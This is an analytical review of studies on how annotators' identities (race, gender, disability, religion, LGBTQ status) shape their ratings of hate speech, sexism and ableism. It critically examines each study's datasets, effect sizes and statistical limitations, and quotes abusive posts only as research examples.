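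White raters' scores were higher than those of raters of colour by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This is the reverse of what the own-race results from the same corpus would suggest. The groups also differed in which words they associated with high scores, but this difference, though real, was small and explained only 1.9% of the variation that remained after accounting for the pattern common to all raters. Words for violence and disease were more strongly associated with high scores among white raters, while indirect remarks about race and Spanish words were more strongly associated with them among raters of colour.

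When Ostrowicki and Plisiecki repeated the analysis with a different map of word meanings, the overall difference remained, but the groups of words changed considerably. They advise treating these groups as a source of hypotheses, so the idea that raters of colour notice subtler insults is only a hypothesis. They also treated all ratings as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

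A more basic problem may be their outcome measure, which appears to be the corpus's continuous hate speech score. The Rasch model estimates this score once for each comment, from all its raters' answers. If so, a Black rater and a white rater of the same comment would be assigned the same score, and the analysis cannot show that they judged it differently. The small gap would reflect which comments each group received, or which ones each group marked as being about people of colour. For example, if raters of colour recognised a larger number of mild remarks as being about people of colour, their average score would be lower for that reason alone.

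### Tweets about immigration

If the racial gap comes from beliefs about racism in general, it should also appear when a rater's own group is not the main target. Dolan's *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (2025) describes a study that the psychologist Joel Martinez published in 2024. Martinez recruited roughly 100 Black, 100 Latino and 100 white people to rate tweets about Donald Trump's border wall and his ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The tweets ranged from calls for violence to coded political language. Participants rated each tweet three times on a scale from 1 (not at all racist) to 9 (extremely racist). Martinez excluded participants whose ratings were inconsistent, which left 306.

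White participants gave lower ratings on average than Black or Latino participants, and a second sample of 301 people produced similar results. Latino participants could be reacting to attacks on people like themselves. This explanation is less likely for most Black participants, although some Black Americans are immigrants or Muslims. Black participants' higher ratings are more consistent with a broader view of racism than with loyalty to their own group.

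Three kinds of belief partly explained why individuals disagreed: political ideology, a preference for social hierarchy, and symbolic racism (the belief that racial inequality comes from a lack of effort and not from discrimination). This supports the explanation from beliefs, but beliefs that explain disagreement among individuals may not explain the average gap between races. Among Sap's participants, politics explained individual disagreement but not that gap.

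Martinez also found as much disagreement within each racial group as in the whole sample. The groups' average ratings could still differ. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points in each of two equally sized groups, and the groups' averages differ by half a point, the standard deviation of all the ratings together is 2.02. Knowing a person's race would then help very little in predicting how they will rate a tweet, but changing the racial make-up of a large panel would still move the average.

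People with similar backgrounds can also disagree a great deal about what is racist. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people with similar social and demographic characteristics label 3,000 Italian comments on immigration as racist or not. One rater labeled 379 comments racist, while another labeled 1,575 racist. The ten raters unanimously labeled 5.2% of the comments racist and 23.8% not racist. Their overall agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.389).

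Cucco and colleagues treat racism as a latent trait, a hidden quantity that they infer from the labels. In their version of item response theory, the comments take the place of the students and the raters take the place of the exam questions:

probability of the label "racist" = Φ(λθ − γ)

θ is how racist the comment is, with 0 as the average. γ is the rater's threshold, and λ is how closely the rater's labels follow θ. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. For a comment of average severity, the rater with the highest threshold (2.03) has a 2% chance of calling it racist, and the one with the lowest (−0.12) has a 55% chance.

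The researchers used a model to estimate how many scales of racism the ratings required. The result was two scales with a correlation of 0.60, one for a cluster of six raters and one for the other four. One value of θ per comment would have been enough if raters had differed only in their thresholds and in how closely they followed a single scale. The clusters differ in which comments they consider more racist, not in how strict they are, since both contain raters with high and low thresholds.

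Comments that one cluster placed high and the other low contained more political words than those on which both agreed. This suggests that the clusters disagree about where opinion about immigration turns into racism. Political beliefs may well explain the split, but the analysis does not connect the clusters to the raters' beliefs, and a split of six and four people may not recur with another ten. The study does show that raters can differ systematically in what they call racist without any obvious difference in background.

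### Stereotypes about the target group

Raters' opinions of the group under attack could matter, as well as their beliefs about racism in general. Someone who looks down on a group may find insults to it less objectionable. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* with 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans.

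Participants first rated a typical member of each of eight groups on 8-point scales for friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. The groups were women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. The researchers averaged the first three ratings to measure warmth and used intelligence to measure competence. Participants then read a definition of hate speech and applied it to 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. The researchers had chosen posts that divided earlier expert raters, so participants' opinions could easily affect their labels.

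Raters applied 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point of competence they gave that group. At that rate, someone who gave the group the highest score for intelligence would apply about 23% more hate labels than someone who gave it the lowest. That is less than one extra post for a person who would otherwise label three of the seven posts as hate speech. How warm raters considered the group made no significant difference.

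Participants also disagreed with others more often about groups they considered less competent. An extra point of competence went with 25% lower odds of disagreement. (The paper describes this as 25% higher odds for each point less, but the same coefficient gives 34% in that direction.)

These are associations, since the experiment did not change raters' opinions of a group to see whether their labels changed. Sympathy with a group could raise both the intelligence score raters give it and the number of hate labels they apply. But we would then expect warmth to matter too, and it showed no clear effect.

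Stereotypes could contribute to an own-group effect if people think more highly of their own group than outsiders do, but the contribution would probably be small. If Black raters scored the intelligence of a typical Black person two points higher than white raters did, the 3% figure implies only about 6% more hate labels from Black raters. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did not include the raters' own group membership in this analysis, so it does not show whether such a difference exists.

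The idea also implies that outsiders should be quicker to see hate against Asian people than against Black people. According to earlier research cited by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, Americans tend to stereotype Asian people as competent, and low-income Black people as neither competent nor warm. In ModelCitizens, however, Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders rated posts about Asian people lower than Asian raters did, and posts about Black people higher than Black raters did. This gives the prediction no support, though it is only a loose test because the posts about the two groups were different.

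### Where the explanation from beliefs runs into trouble

Beliefs about racism can explain the small gap between Black and white participants in Sap's first study, and they plausibly explain why Black people rated anti-immigrant tweets as more racist than white people did. They are a weaker explanation for results that depend on which group a comment attacks.

Raters who believe racism is common should be more likely to see hate against any minority. But that belief shouldn't make white raters react more strongly to attacks on white people, and in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus they did. Resentment of minorities might have this effect if it goes together with a feeling that white people are now the ones treated unfairly. The corpus records raters' politics but not their beliefs about racism, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

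The contrast between Asian and Black raters in ModelCitizens is harder to explain. Both groups mostly vote for Democrats in the United States, and a general belief that prejudice is widespread should push their ratings in the same direction, not opposite ones. The Black raters may have held unusual views, but the dataset doesn't record them.

The beliefs of raters outside the targeted group may matter more than those of raters within it. An outsider who has heard a great deal about racism against Black people but little about racism against Asians might overestimate the harm of an anti-Black post and underestimate the harm of an anti-Asian one. A single score for racist beliefs would not capture this difference, because the person's beliefs vary by group.

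This explanation could fit almost any result if one assumed whatever beliefs were needed. To test it, researchers would have to ask raters how common and how serious they think prejudice against each group is, preferably some days before the rating task, and then have the same people rate attacks on several groups. If Asian and non-Asian raters who gave the same answers about anti-Asian prejudice still differed more on anti-Asian comments than on others, those beliefs could not fully explain the difference.

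## Sexist speech: how women and men rate it

Sexism should be the easiest kind of hate speech to use for separating group membership from belief, because women are easy to recruit as raters. According to research cited by Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, women are the majority of crowd workers in the United States, though a minority in most other countries. If women and men differ by 0.3 standard deviations in how strictly they rate, a study with equal numbers of each needs about 350 raters for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a minority that made up 2% of the raters, the same chance of detecting a difference that size would require about 4,400.

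Few researchers have taken advantage of this. The three studies that compare women and men most directly had 80, 109 and 43 raters. With 100 raters, a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations would be statistically significant only about a third of the time, when chance had increased the measured difference to about 0.4 or more. Studies this small can easily miss a real difference, and the differences they find are likely to be exaggerated.

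### Statements about women

Wojatzki and colleagues (2018), in *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, asked 40 women and 40 men to judge how hateful each of 400 German assertions about women was and whether they agreed with it. Women and men judged the extreme cases consistently.

Any two groups are most likely to agree about extreme cases. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, an analysis of 5,665 ratings of 1,133 social media comments, found the most agreement on barely hateful comments and the least on moderately hateful ones. If women and men differ, the gap should be easiest to find in less extreme statements. One example from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus is the remark about men having to be funny, which women found more insulting than men did, though neither group considered it hate speech.

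*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that the German assertions were scored by best-worst scaling, in which people see a few items at a time and pick the most and least extreme. The resulting scores only place each statement relative to the others. If women found every statement more hateful than men did but ranked them in the same order, both groups would have the same scores. The comparison can therefore show whether women and men rank the statements alike, but not whether women are stricter.

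Wojatzki and colleagues also found that people rarely considered a statement hateful unless they disagreed with it. The link was strong enough that a classifier based on agreement judgements easily outperformed a standard one based on the words. This suggests how women's and men's ratings of mild statements could differ. If more men than women agree that mothers of small children should stay at home, for instance, fewer men will consider the claim hateful. But disagreeing with a statement and objecting to it are so closely related that this explanation leaves open why women and men disagree about the statement.

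### Tweets sent to public figures

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) used real tweets addressed to seven authors, journalists and activists who were likely to attract sexist abuse. A woman and a man on the research team labelled the tweets, and a legal expert settled their disagreements. The final set had 140 tweets, 50 of them labelled hateful.

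In the first phase, 109 American crowd workers each labelled 15 of the tweets as hate speech or not. The 44 women labelled 42.4% of the tweets they saw as hate speech, and the 65 men labelled 31.4%. The gap is statistically significant, at about 0.56 standard deviations. A randomly chosen woman from this group would have labelled a larger share than a randomly chosen man about 65% of the time.

In the second phase, the workers labelled another 15 tweets, choosing between "not hate speech" and five kinds of sexist hate speech, such as threats or sexualised abuse. The difference between women and men was no longer significant. The overall share of tweets labelled as hate speech rose from about 36% to 59%, a change twice as large as the gender gap in the first phase. Careless answers may explain some of the rise, because five of the six options now counted as hate speech, and someone clicking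 at random would choose one of them 83% of the time.

Women's higher figure in the first phase does not show that they were better at recognising hate speech. Their labels matched the experts' 63.1% of the time and men's 65.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both rates are poor, since a worker who labelled every tweet "not hate speech" would have matched the experts about 64% of the time. The experts may also be wrong about some of the tweets.

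The study also can't separate an own-group effect from general strictness, because the workers judged only sexist abuse. The same women might have been just as strict about insults to immigrants.

### A comparison with sexual harassment

Psychologists have long studied a similar question, whether women and men regard the same behaviour as sexual harassment. A 2001 meta-analysis of such studies by Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett found that women regarded a broader range of behaviour as harassment than men did, with an overall difference of 0.30 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen woman would rate the behaviour as more harassing than a randomly chosen man would about 58% of the time.

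The difference between women and men was larger for derogatory attitudes towards women, pressure to go on dates and physical sexual contact than for sexual propositions and sexual coercion, such as making a promotion depend on sex. Almost everyone recognises coercion as harassment, so women and men can't differ much on it. This fits the agreement about extreme statements in the German study. Severity can't fully explain the pattern, though, because unwanted sexual contact is also serious and the difference there was one of the larger ones.

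Sexist comments most resemble the derogatory attitudes, so this research gives some reason to expect women to rate them higher. It also suggests that the gap of 0.56 in the study of tweets may be too large. With 109 raters, the margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, which includes 0.30. But the harassment studies are at least 25 years old, and many people's views of such behaviour have changed since. A person judging harassment also usually knows who did what to whom, whereas a rater often sees a tweet without the conversation around it.

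### Who labels the sexism datasets

Dataset makers often choose raters by gender in ways that rule out a useful comparison between women and men. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), which introduced the widely used English dataset EDOS, recruited 19 raters, all women. Twelve of them answered a survey about their experience of sexism online. All twelve had seen other people targeted, and seven had been targets themselves.

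For the Arabic dataset in *What Majority Labels Hide*, two men and one woman labelled the comments in each dialect. If the woman disagrees with both men, she is outvoted. A difference between her and them would also be weak evidence of a gender difference, since she may be unusual in other ways.

The EXIST datasets are much better suited to the question. *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection* (Tahaei and Bergler, 2024) examines a version in which 725 people from 45 countries labelled 6,920 English and Spanish tweets. Six people labelled each tweet, and the data include their gender, age, education, country and ethnicity.

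According to *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), the raters worked in fixed panels of six, and each panel labelled about 57 tweets that no other panel saw. The English-language raters each labelled between 10.5% and 93.0% of their tweets as sexist, with an average of 41.8%. Some of that range must come from differences between the batches of tweets. A fair test would compare women and men within each panel, because they judged the same tweets. With 123 panels, this comparison would be far more informative than any of the small studies.

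Tahaei and Bergler trained one classifier on the tweets alone and others that also received the raters' gender, age, education and ethnicity. With the added information, the score for detecting sexism rose from 0.78 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. They take this as evidence that information about the raters helps classifiers detect sexism.

The improvement is weak evidence that women and men label differently. The classifiers were trained to predict the majority label, which is the same for all six raters of a tweet, so one rater's gender should add very little. The models with rater details also received six copies of every tweet, while the basic model received one, and this extra training may have produced the improvement. A control with randomly assigned genders, like the one in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, would show how much of the improvement came from information about the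 raters.

Even a clear gender gap in EXIST would need careful interpretation, because the dataset counts tweets that report or criticise sexism as sexist. One example is a teacher's remark that a young pupil "could not believe he'd lost a race against a girl". In the Arabic dataset, by contrast, a woman's account of her own mistreatment does not count as sexist. If women labelled more EXIST tweets as sexist, it might be because they recognise stories about sexism more quickly, rather than because they are more easily offended. Researchers could check this using EXIST's second question, which is about what the tweet's writer intended.

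### Attitudes to women and feminism

Attitudes to women and feminism might explain a gender gap in ratings of sexism, much as beliefs about racism could explain the racial gap in ratings of anti-Black posts. For example, men may label fewer comments as sexist than women do because they are more likely to think feminism has gone too far.

Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 19 women and 24 men in the United Kingdom label 1,600 comments from EDOS and another dataset. The raters also answered questions measuring right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for tradition and conventional authority), social dominance orientation (approval of hierarchies between groups) and hostile neosexism. Hostile neosexism includes opposition to policies that improve women's status and the belief that feminism has put men at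 an unfair disadvantage.

A regression compared people with high scores on each scale with people who had moderate scores:

| Raters | Compared with | Odds ratio for a "sexist" label |
|---|---|---|
| High social dominance orientation | Moderate | 0.18 |
| High hostile neosexism | Moderate | 0.21 |
| High authoritarianism | Moderate | 13.6 |
| Men | Women | 3.2 |

Surprisingly, among people with the same attitudes, men had about three times the odds that women had of labelling a comment as sexist. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 9.2, and it was no longer statistically significant after Jiang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.073).

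Men could also have a higher odds ratio in this table and still have labelled comments as sexist less often than women overall. If more men than women had high neosexism scores, those attitudes would lower the number of comments men labelled as sexist, but the regression removes that effect from the odds ratio.

The other odds ratios also need caution. The raters agreed little more than they would have by chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.02), so much of the data may be noise. Raters with high authoritarianism had more than 13 times the odds of moderate raters, but those with very high authoritarianism did not differ significantly from moderate raters. This pattern seems more likely to result from dividing 42 people into small categories than from a real effect of authoritarianism.

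Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarians label more comments as sexist because they tend towards benevolent sexism, which seems favourable to women but confines them to traditional roles. One example is the belief that men should protect women. Someone with this attitude may strongly object to crude language about a woman but see nothing wrong with telling her to stay at home. Hostile sexism, by contrast, is open antagonism towards women.

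The study of tweets gives this idea some support. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that workers with higher scores for benevolent sexism labelled more tweets as hate speech, with correlations of 0.34 in the first phase and 0.50 in the second. For hostile sexism, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.13. In the first phase, right-leaning workers labelled 41.5% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 28.9% for left-leaning workers. In the study by Sap and colleagues, conservatives gave anti-Black posts lower ratings than liberals did, so whether conservatives or liberals rate more strictly may depend on the kind of abuse.

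Carelessness could also explain these results. Workers with higher benevolent sexism scores agreed less with the experts, while conscientious workers agreed more with them and used the hate speech label less often. Because only about a third of the tweets are hateful, workers who click without reading will label too many as hate speech. They may also agree with questionnaire statements they haven't thought about. Together, these habits would produce a correlation between benevolent sexism scores and hate speech labels even if the attitude had no effect.

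Hettiachchi and colleagues tested gender, politics and attitudes separately, so their results can't show whether attitudes explain the gap between women and men. They also interviewed nine other crowd workers, three of them women. Two of the women wanted to allow some offensive speech. One of them said earlier tasks had taught her to expect real hate speech to involve a call to violence, or at least something worse than political incorrectness. A man in his sixties preferred to err on the side of caution. Nine people are far too few to compare women with men, but several said they followed the instructions even when they disagreed with them, because they wanted to be paid. That habit would narrow any gap.

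EDOS is a further reason not to treat a high number of sexism labels as a sign of women's influence. The original raters, all women who had spent two months on the task, labelled 299 of 1,200 comments as sexist. Jiang and colleagues recruited a mixed crowd, mostly men, whose majority vote labelled 406 of the same comments as sexist. The two groups also differed in experience, and the crowd's labels were very inconsistent.

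### Are women stricter about abuse in general?

Women do not seem consistently stricter than men about all kinds of abuse. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wulczyn and colleagues in which women, on average, gave Wikipedia comments lower toxicity ratings than men did. In the larger 2021 survey by Kumar and colleagues, women's odds of calling a random comment toxic were 0.95 times men's. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, however, men tended to judge posts about most targets less hateful than other raters did.

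If women are slightly more lenient about general rudeness, the raw gap between women's and men's ratings of sexist comments will understate any own-group effect. This leniency could also help explain why women in ModelCitizens rated posts about women as less toxic than outsiders did.

Women and men appear to rate text similarly when the task doesn't involve abuse. Biester and colleagues compared them on four tasks: judging the emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of short texts and how committed a speaker was to a claim. The only significant difference was in the sentiment task, where men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often. Women agreed with other women no more than they agreed with men. A gap in how women and men rate sexist comments is therefore unlikely to come from a general difference in how they use rating scales.

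Women and men can give similar ratings on average and still disagree about particular comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for such disagreement in the data from Kumar and colleagues, Sap and colleagues and the two sets of chatbot conversations. They measured polarisation, the extent to which ratings of a comment form two separate peaks instead of one. They checked whether ratings within a group, such as women, were less polarised than those within random groups of the same size. Lower polarisation within the group would mean that some of the disagreement is between women and men.

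Gender and race consistently accounted for some of the polarisation in the four datasets. This is compatible with the odds ratio of 0.95, because women may find some comments worse than men do and others milder. However, the polarisation measure does not show which group rated a comment as worse, and the comments cover many subjects, so it does not show that women and men were divided over sexism. It also needs at least three ratings from a group, and most comments in the Kumar data have only five in total, so at most one gender can be measured on each of those. A more direct test would be to label the sexist comments and check whether the gender split is greater on them.

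### Differences among women

Women are such a large group that they are unlikely to all regard the same remarks as attacks on themselves. In the abortion experiments by Enock and colleagues, all the abuse was misogynistic, but participants flagged more of it when the target was a woman who shared their side on abortion. A woman who opposes abortion may feel little kinship with an abortion-rights campaigner, even when a stranger insults both of them as women. In the chatbot data, Homan and colleagues found that South Asian and East Asian women differed from white raters in opposite directions.

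Age and politics could matter as much as gender, but the direct comparisons of women and men include too few raters to divide the women further. EXIST could help with age, since its raters fall into three bands (18 to 22, 23 to 45, and 46 or older). Other sexism datasets draw on a much narrower range of raters. Of the twelve EDOS raters who answered the survey, eleven were 30 or younger, eleven had a university degree, and ten were white. The raters of the Arabic dataset were between 20 and 31. If older and younger women disagree about whether a remark is condescending, the labels in these datasets will mostly reflect the younger women's view.

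## Insults that outsiders miss: LGBTQ, religious, immigrant and disabled raters

Loyalty, past harassment and beliefs about prejudice can change how bad a comment seems to someone who understands it. A rater may also fail to notice that a comment is an attack. This is unlikely with crude abuse and more likely with a remark that relies on a stereotype, a coded phrase or a piece of history that outsiders don't know.

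### Recognition and severity

One of the posts in *Activating the Annotator* reads, "Demographic change at this pace isn't natural. Someone is choosing this." Suppose two people score it from 1 to 5, and both consider anything above 3 hateful. The first is Jewish and knows the conspiracy theory that a hidden elite, which believers often identify as Jews, is bringing in immigrants to replace white people. She takes the post as a reference to it and gives it a 4. The second has never heard of the theory, so he assumes "someone" means the government and gives the post a 2. Although they have the same threshold and would be equally appalled by the theory, they score the post differently because only she connects it to the theory.

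The two raters differ in whether they recognized the insult. If the second rater had understood the reference and still given the post a 2, the two would differ in how severe they judged it to be.

The labels alone can't show whether other raters missed the reference or recognised it but didn't consider the post hateful. Suppose 80% of Jewish raters and 40% of other raters recognise the reference. If three-quarters of those who recognise it in each group label the post hateful, and no one who misses it does, then 60% of Jewish raters and 30% of the others will label it hateful. The result would be the same if 80% of both groups recognised the reference but only 37.5% of the other raters who did so considered the post hateful.

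However, the two explanations predict different patterns. If the gap arises because outsiders don't recognize the insult, it should be wide for coded remarks, close to zero for open abuse, and disappear once someone explains the remark to them. If outsiders recognize the insult but consider it less severe, the gap should remain even after the remark is explained. It should also appear with open abuse, unless the abuse is so extreme that everyone gives it the top score. Dataset makers could therefore close a gap in recognition by briefing outsiders on common codes and stereotypes, but a briefing wouldn't change how much harm outsiders think a remark does.

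Recognizing what a comment means can also lower in-group ratings. An invented example is "Of course deaf people can't drive. How would they hear the traffic lights?" A deaf rater who has often heard this belief will probably see that the writer is making fun of it, while a hearing rater who reads quickly may see only an insult to deaf people. The sarcastic news comment about a suspect who was "not brown enough" may have divided African American and control raters in this way. Better recognition should therefore raise in-group scores for veiled attacks and lower them for jokes about prejudice, so the average could rise or fall.

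### Disabled raters and ableist comments

Comments about disability are a promising place to look for differences in which raters recognize an insult. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) attributes much of the harm here to assumptions in everyday language rather than explicit hate.

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments, meaning comments that express prejudice against disabled people, and 25 other comments. They classified 113 of the ableist comments as implicit, such as telling someone how brave they are for living with a disability, and 62 as explicit, such as slurs and threats. They then had 130 disabled people and 60 people without disabilities score up to ten comments each, from 1 to 10, for toxicity and for ableism. The average scores were:

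| | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Ableist comments: toxicity** | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| **Ableist comments: ableism** | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| **Other comments: toxicity** | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| **Other comments: ableism** | 2.23 | 2.25 |

Disabled raters gave the ableist comments significantly higher toxicity scores than non-disabled raters did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on the other comments. The gap between them was 0.95 points larger on the ableist comments, on a ten-point scale. This may be a sizeable own-group effect, or disabled raters may be stricter about attacks on any group. The study can't rule out the second explanation because its other comments were harmless, such as a complaint that Reddit is toxic, and included no attacks on other groups.

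The choice of comments also favoured disabled raters. Phutane and colleagues searched Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people called out ableist speech, and added examples that disabled people had reported in earlier research. Disabled people had therefore already recognised many of these comments as ableist, and the collection was very unlikely to include a remark that they had all overlooked.

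On the other hand, the survey helped outsiders by defining ableism and introducing each comment as something a disabled person reads on social media. A crowd worker who saw the same remark among thousands of unrelated posts would have neither clue, so the gap in recognition might be wider in ordinary dataset labeling.

The most useful test would compare the gap between disabled and non-disabled raters on implicit comments with the gap on explicit ones. Phutane and colleagues made this comparison only between disabled raters and AI systems. On explicit comments, the toxicity scores from four language models did not differ significantly from those of disabled raters, but three of the four scored implicit comments lower than disabled raters did. For example, disabled raters gave an average of 9.67 to a comment that called autism a gift because it "makes you smart", while GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

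The models' answers about ableism suggest that they detected it in implicit comments even when they gave those comments low toxicity scores. Claude, one of the models with lower toxicity scores, gave the ableist comments an average of 8.23 for ableism, which is higher than the disabled raters' average, but only 6.50 for toxicity. It apparently rated ableism as less toxic than disabled people did. Non-disabled people could also recognize ableism but consider it less toxic, so a low toxicity score is not evidence that they missed it.

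The closest example of the reverse, a harmless comment mistaken for an attack, is a comment in capital letters that said a word for people with dwarfism was a slur and still affected them. Disabled raters gave it 1.33 for ableism because it criticised the slur instead of using it, but the AI models Claude and Llama gave it 6.6 and 6.0. Phutane and colleagues do not report how non-disabled people rated this comment. Across all 25 non-ableist comments, disabled and non-disabled raters gave almost the same average ableism score, so there is no sign that non-disabled people generally mistook harmless comments for attacks.

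The in-group in this study was also broad. The main comparison counts every disabled participant as an insider for every comment, and their disabilities included psychological disorders, blindness, deafness, autism and impaired mobility. A person with attention deficit disorder may know no more than anyone else about the stereotypes that blind people face. If recognizing an insult depends on specific knowledge, matching raters to comments about their own disability should widen the gap between insiders and outsiders.

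### Muslim raters and tweets about Brexit

For *Whose Opinions Matter?* (2021), Akhtar, Basile and Patti recruited three volunteers with a Muslim background who were immigrants, or children of immigrants, to Europe and the UK. Three researchers with a Western background served as a control group. All six labelled the same 1,120 tweets from the days around the 2016 Brexit referendum, selected using keywords about immigration, Islam and foreigners.

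According to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition that reused the data, all six raters agreed on 69% of the tweets. Nearly all of these were tweets they judged not hateful, and only 13 were tweets that all six called hate speech. The two groups completely disagreed on 62 tweets, and in every case the Muslim raters saw hate speech and the control group did not.

The six raters also judged whether each tweet was aggressive, offensive or contained a stereotype. These are the tweets on which each group was unanimous but the groups disagreed:

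| Label | Only the Muslim raters applied it | Only the control group applied it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hate speech** | 62 | 0 |
| **Offensiveness** | 49 | 1 |
| **Aggressiveness** | 9 | 3 |
| **Stereotype** | 7 | 5 |

A split of 62 to 0 is too lopsided to come from random slips, but it could arise if three of the raters just happened to be strict. Akhtar and colleagues checked whether dividing the six raters in other ways produced equally sharp disagreement. For hate speech, the real division was the sharpest, averaging 0.14 on their polarisation index, compared with at most 0.09 for any other. This is some evidence that background matters, but there are only ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so the real division would be the sharpest one time in ten even if background had no effect.

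The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the raters' background from that of their training. The control group had experience labelling text, while the Muslim volunteers were not chosen for such experience. Akhtar and colleagues took their guidelines from earlier Italian work, which they cite for the idea that hate speech involves an explicit call to violence. Experienced raters may have applied that idea more literally.

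The stereotype label shows the most even split, whereas it should show the most one-sided split if the Muslim raters' main advantage had been recognising stereotypes about Muslims and immigrants. In discussing their classifiers, Akhtar and colleagues suggest that experienced labellers may be better at recognising stereotypes because these are often implicit. If so, the control group's training could have hidden an advantage the Muslim raters had over ordinary outsiders.

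The control group doesn't seem to have missed the hostility in the examples either. One of the 62 tweets reads, "Put a loving face of a raping murdering savage refugee terrorist up". Nobody needs to be Muslim or an immigrant to see that this is hostile. The control group may have thought that the tweet was about one terrorist, or that it did not meet the definition of hate speech, while the Muslim raters took it as an attack on refugees.

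The closest case in the other direction was a tweet that proposed boosting exports by deporting Anna Soubry, a British politician who opposed Brexit. Two members of the control group called it hateful, but none of the Muslim raters did. Deportation is a real threat to many immigrants, and a joke about deporting a British member of parliament may have seemed harmless to the Muslim raters.

### Jewish and LGBTQ raters

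In ModelCitizens, Suvarna and colleagues found more amplified harm than missed harm for posts about Jews and LGBTQ people, the opposite of what one would expect if outsiders often missed the insult. The dataset is well suited to finding missed insults because its statements come from ToxiGen, which was built for detecting implicit hate speech.

This does not show that outsiders recognise antisemitic codes as well as Jewish raters do, because the question named the target group, and outsiders don't know the target of many codes. To take an invented example, a remark about "globalist bankers" may sound like a complaint about finance until someone says that it is about Jews.

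When Suvarna and colleagues added conversations to the statements, outsiders less often overlooked harm that LGBTQ raters saw. This fits the idea that outsiders miss some insults because they don't recognize them, since the surrounding comments can make a hidden meaning clearer. But total disagreement over posts about LGBTQ people rose, so outsiders must also have called more posts toxic that LGBTQ raters considered harmless.

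The other evidence on LGBTQ raters is less suited to this question. The LGBTQ pool assembled by Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues labeled slightly more comments as identity attacks than the control pool did, but that result covers comments on all subjects, not just those about LGBTQ people. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus shows a large difference for transgender raters, but it contains many openly hateful posts, so the difference may have little to do with hidden insults.

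Some datasets use community members without comparing them with outsiders. Akhtar and colleagues also analysed 1,859 Italian tweets that five volunteers, recruited through the LGBT organisation Arcigay, had labelled for homophobia. The researchers had too little information to group the volunteers by identity, so they used a computer to find the division with the greatest polarisation. Because this method selects groups that disagree, the results can't show whether LGBTQ people notice more homophobia than outsiders do.

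*Activating the Annotator* cites TIDEs, a transphobia dataset published in 2025 by Lameiro and colleagues, with labels from transgender and nonbinary people. These labels can help train a classifier to recognize what members of the group consider transphobic. To find out what outsiders miss, researchers would need outsiders to label the same text.

### Asking raters to reflect first

*Activating the Annotator* comes closest to isolating whether raters recognize an insult, because its posts seem harmless on the surface. The experiment used 30 artificial posts, ten each on immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality. The researchers wrote the criteria for these posts so that someone with direct experience of the targeted group could plausibly read each one differently, not just react to it more strongly.

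The researchers recruited 104 people in Canada and the United States, half with relevant experience and half without. On immigration, for example, they compared people who had migrated with people who lived where they were born. Each person rated the ten posts on one subject from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), explained every rating in at least 50 words, and said how relevant their identity or experience felt to the post.

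The researchers assigned 60 people to reflect on their experiences first. These people read a short story about a local dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that had celebrated a minority religious holiday. A language model then asked up to five questions about their own lives and turned the answers into a first-person account, which they could consult while rating. The other 44 went straight to the posts. The average harm ratings were:

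| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant experience** | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| **No relevant experience** | 2.68 | 3.08 |

People with relevant experience felt that the posts had more to do with them, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from other people's (p = 0.61). This is surprising because the researchers designed the posts so that inside knowledge would help people judge them. But with 52 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, and it could easily have missed a smaller one.

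"Relevant experience" was also a loose category. Of the 24 people who rated the posts on religion, six were Muslim, three Hindu, three Buddhist and none Jewish. The Hindu and Buddhist raters counted as having relevant experience even though several of the posts were about Muslim practices, such as praying five times a day. Most of the posts on gender and sexuality were about feminism, men or diversity policies, and only a couple touched on transgender people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what Muslim or LGBTQ raters recognise, and it provides no evidence about Jewish raters.

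Reflection raised harm ratings from 2.78 to 3.12 on average (p = 0.029). The increase was larger among people without relevant experience, who after reflecting gave higher ratings than people with experience who had not reflected. Knowledge of codes and stereotypes does not easily explain this, since the conversation did not teach anyone what the posts might mean. When people without relevant experience mentioned their backgrounds, they often drew on something unrelated to the target group. For instance, some who rated posts about gender wrote about class or where they grew up.

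Raters agreed less after reflection, with Krippendorff's alpha falling from 0.111 to 0.066. This suggests that reflection didn't simply help everyone see the same hidden message. The researchers also take the wider spread as evidence that people weren't just giving the answers they thought the study wanted. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because some people may have tried to please the researchers while others did not.

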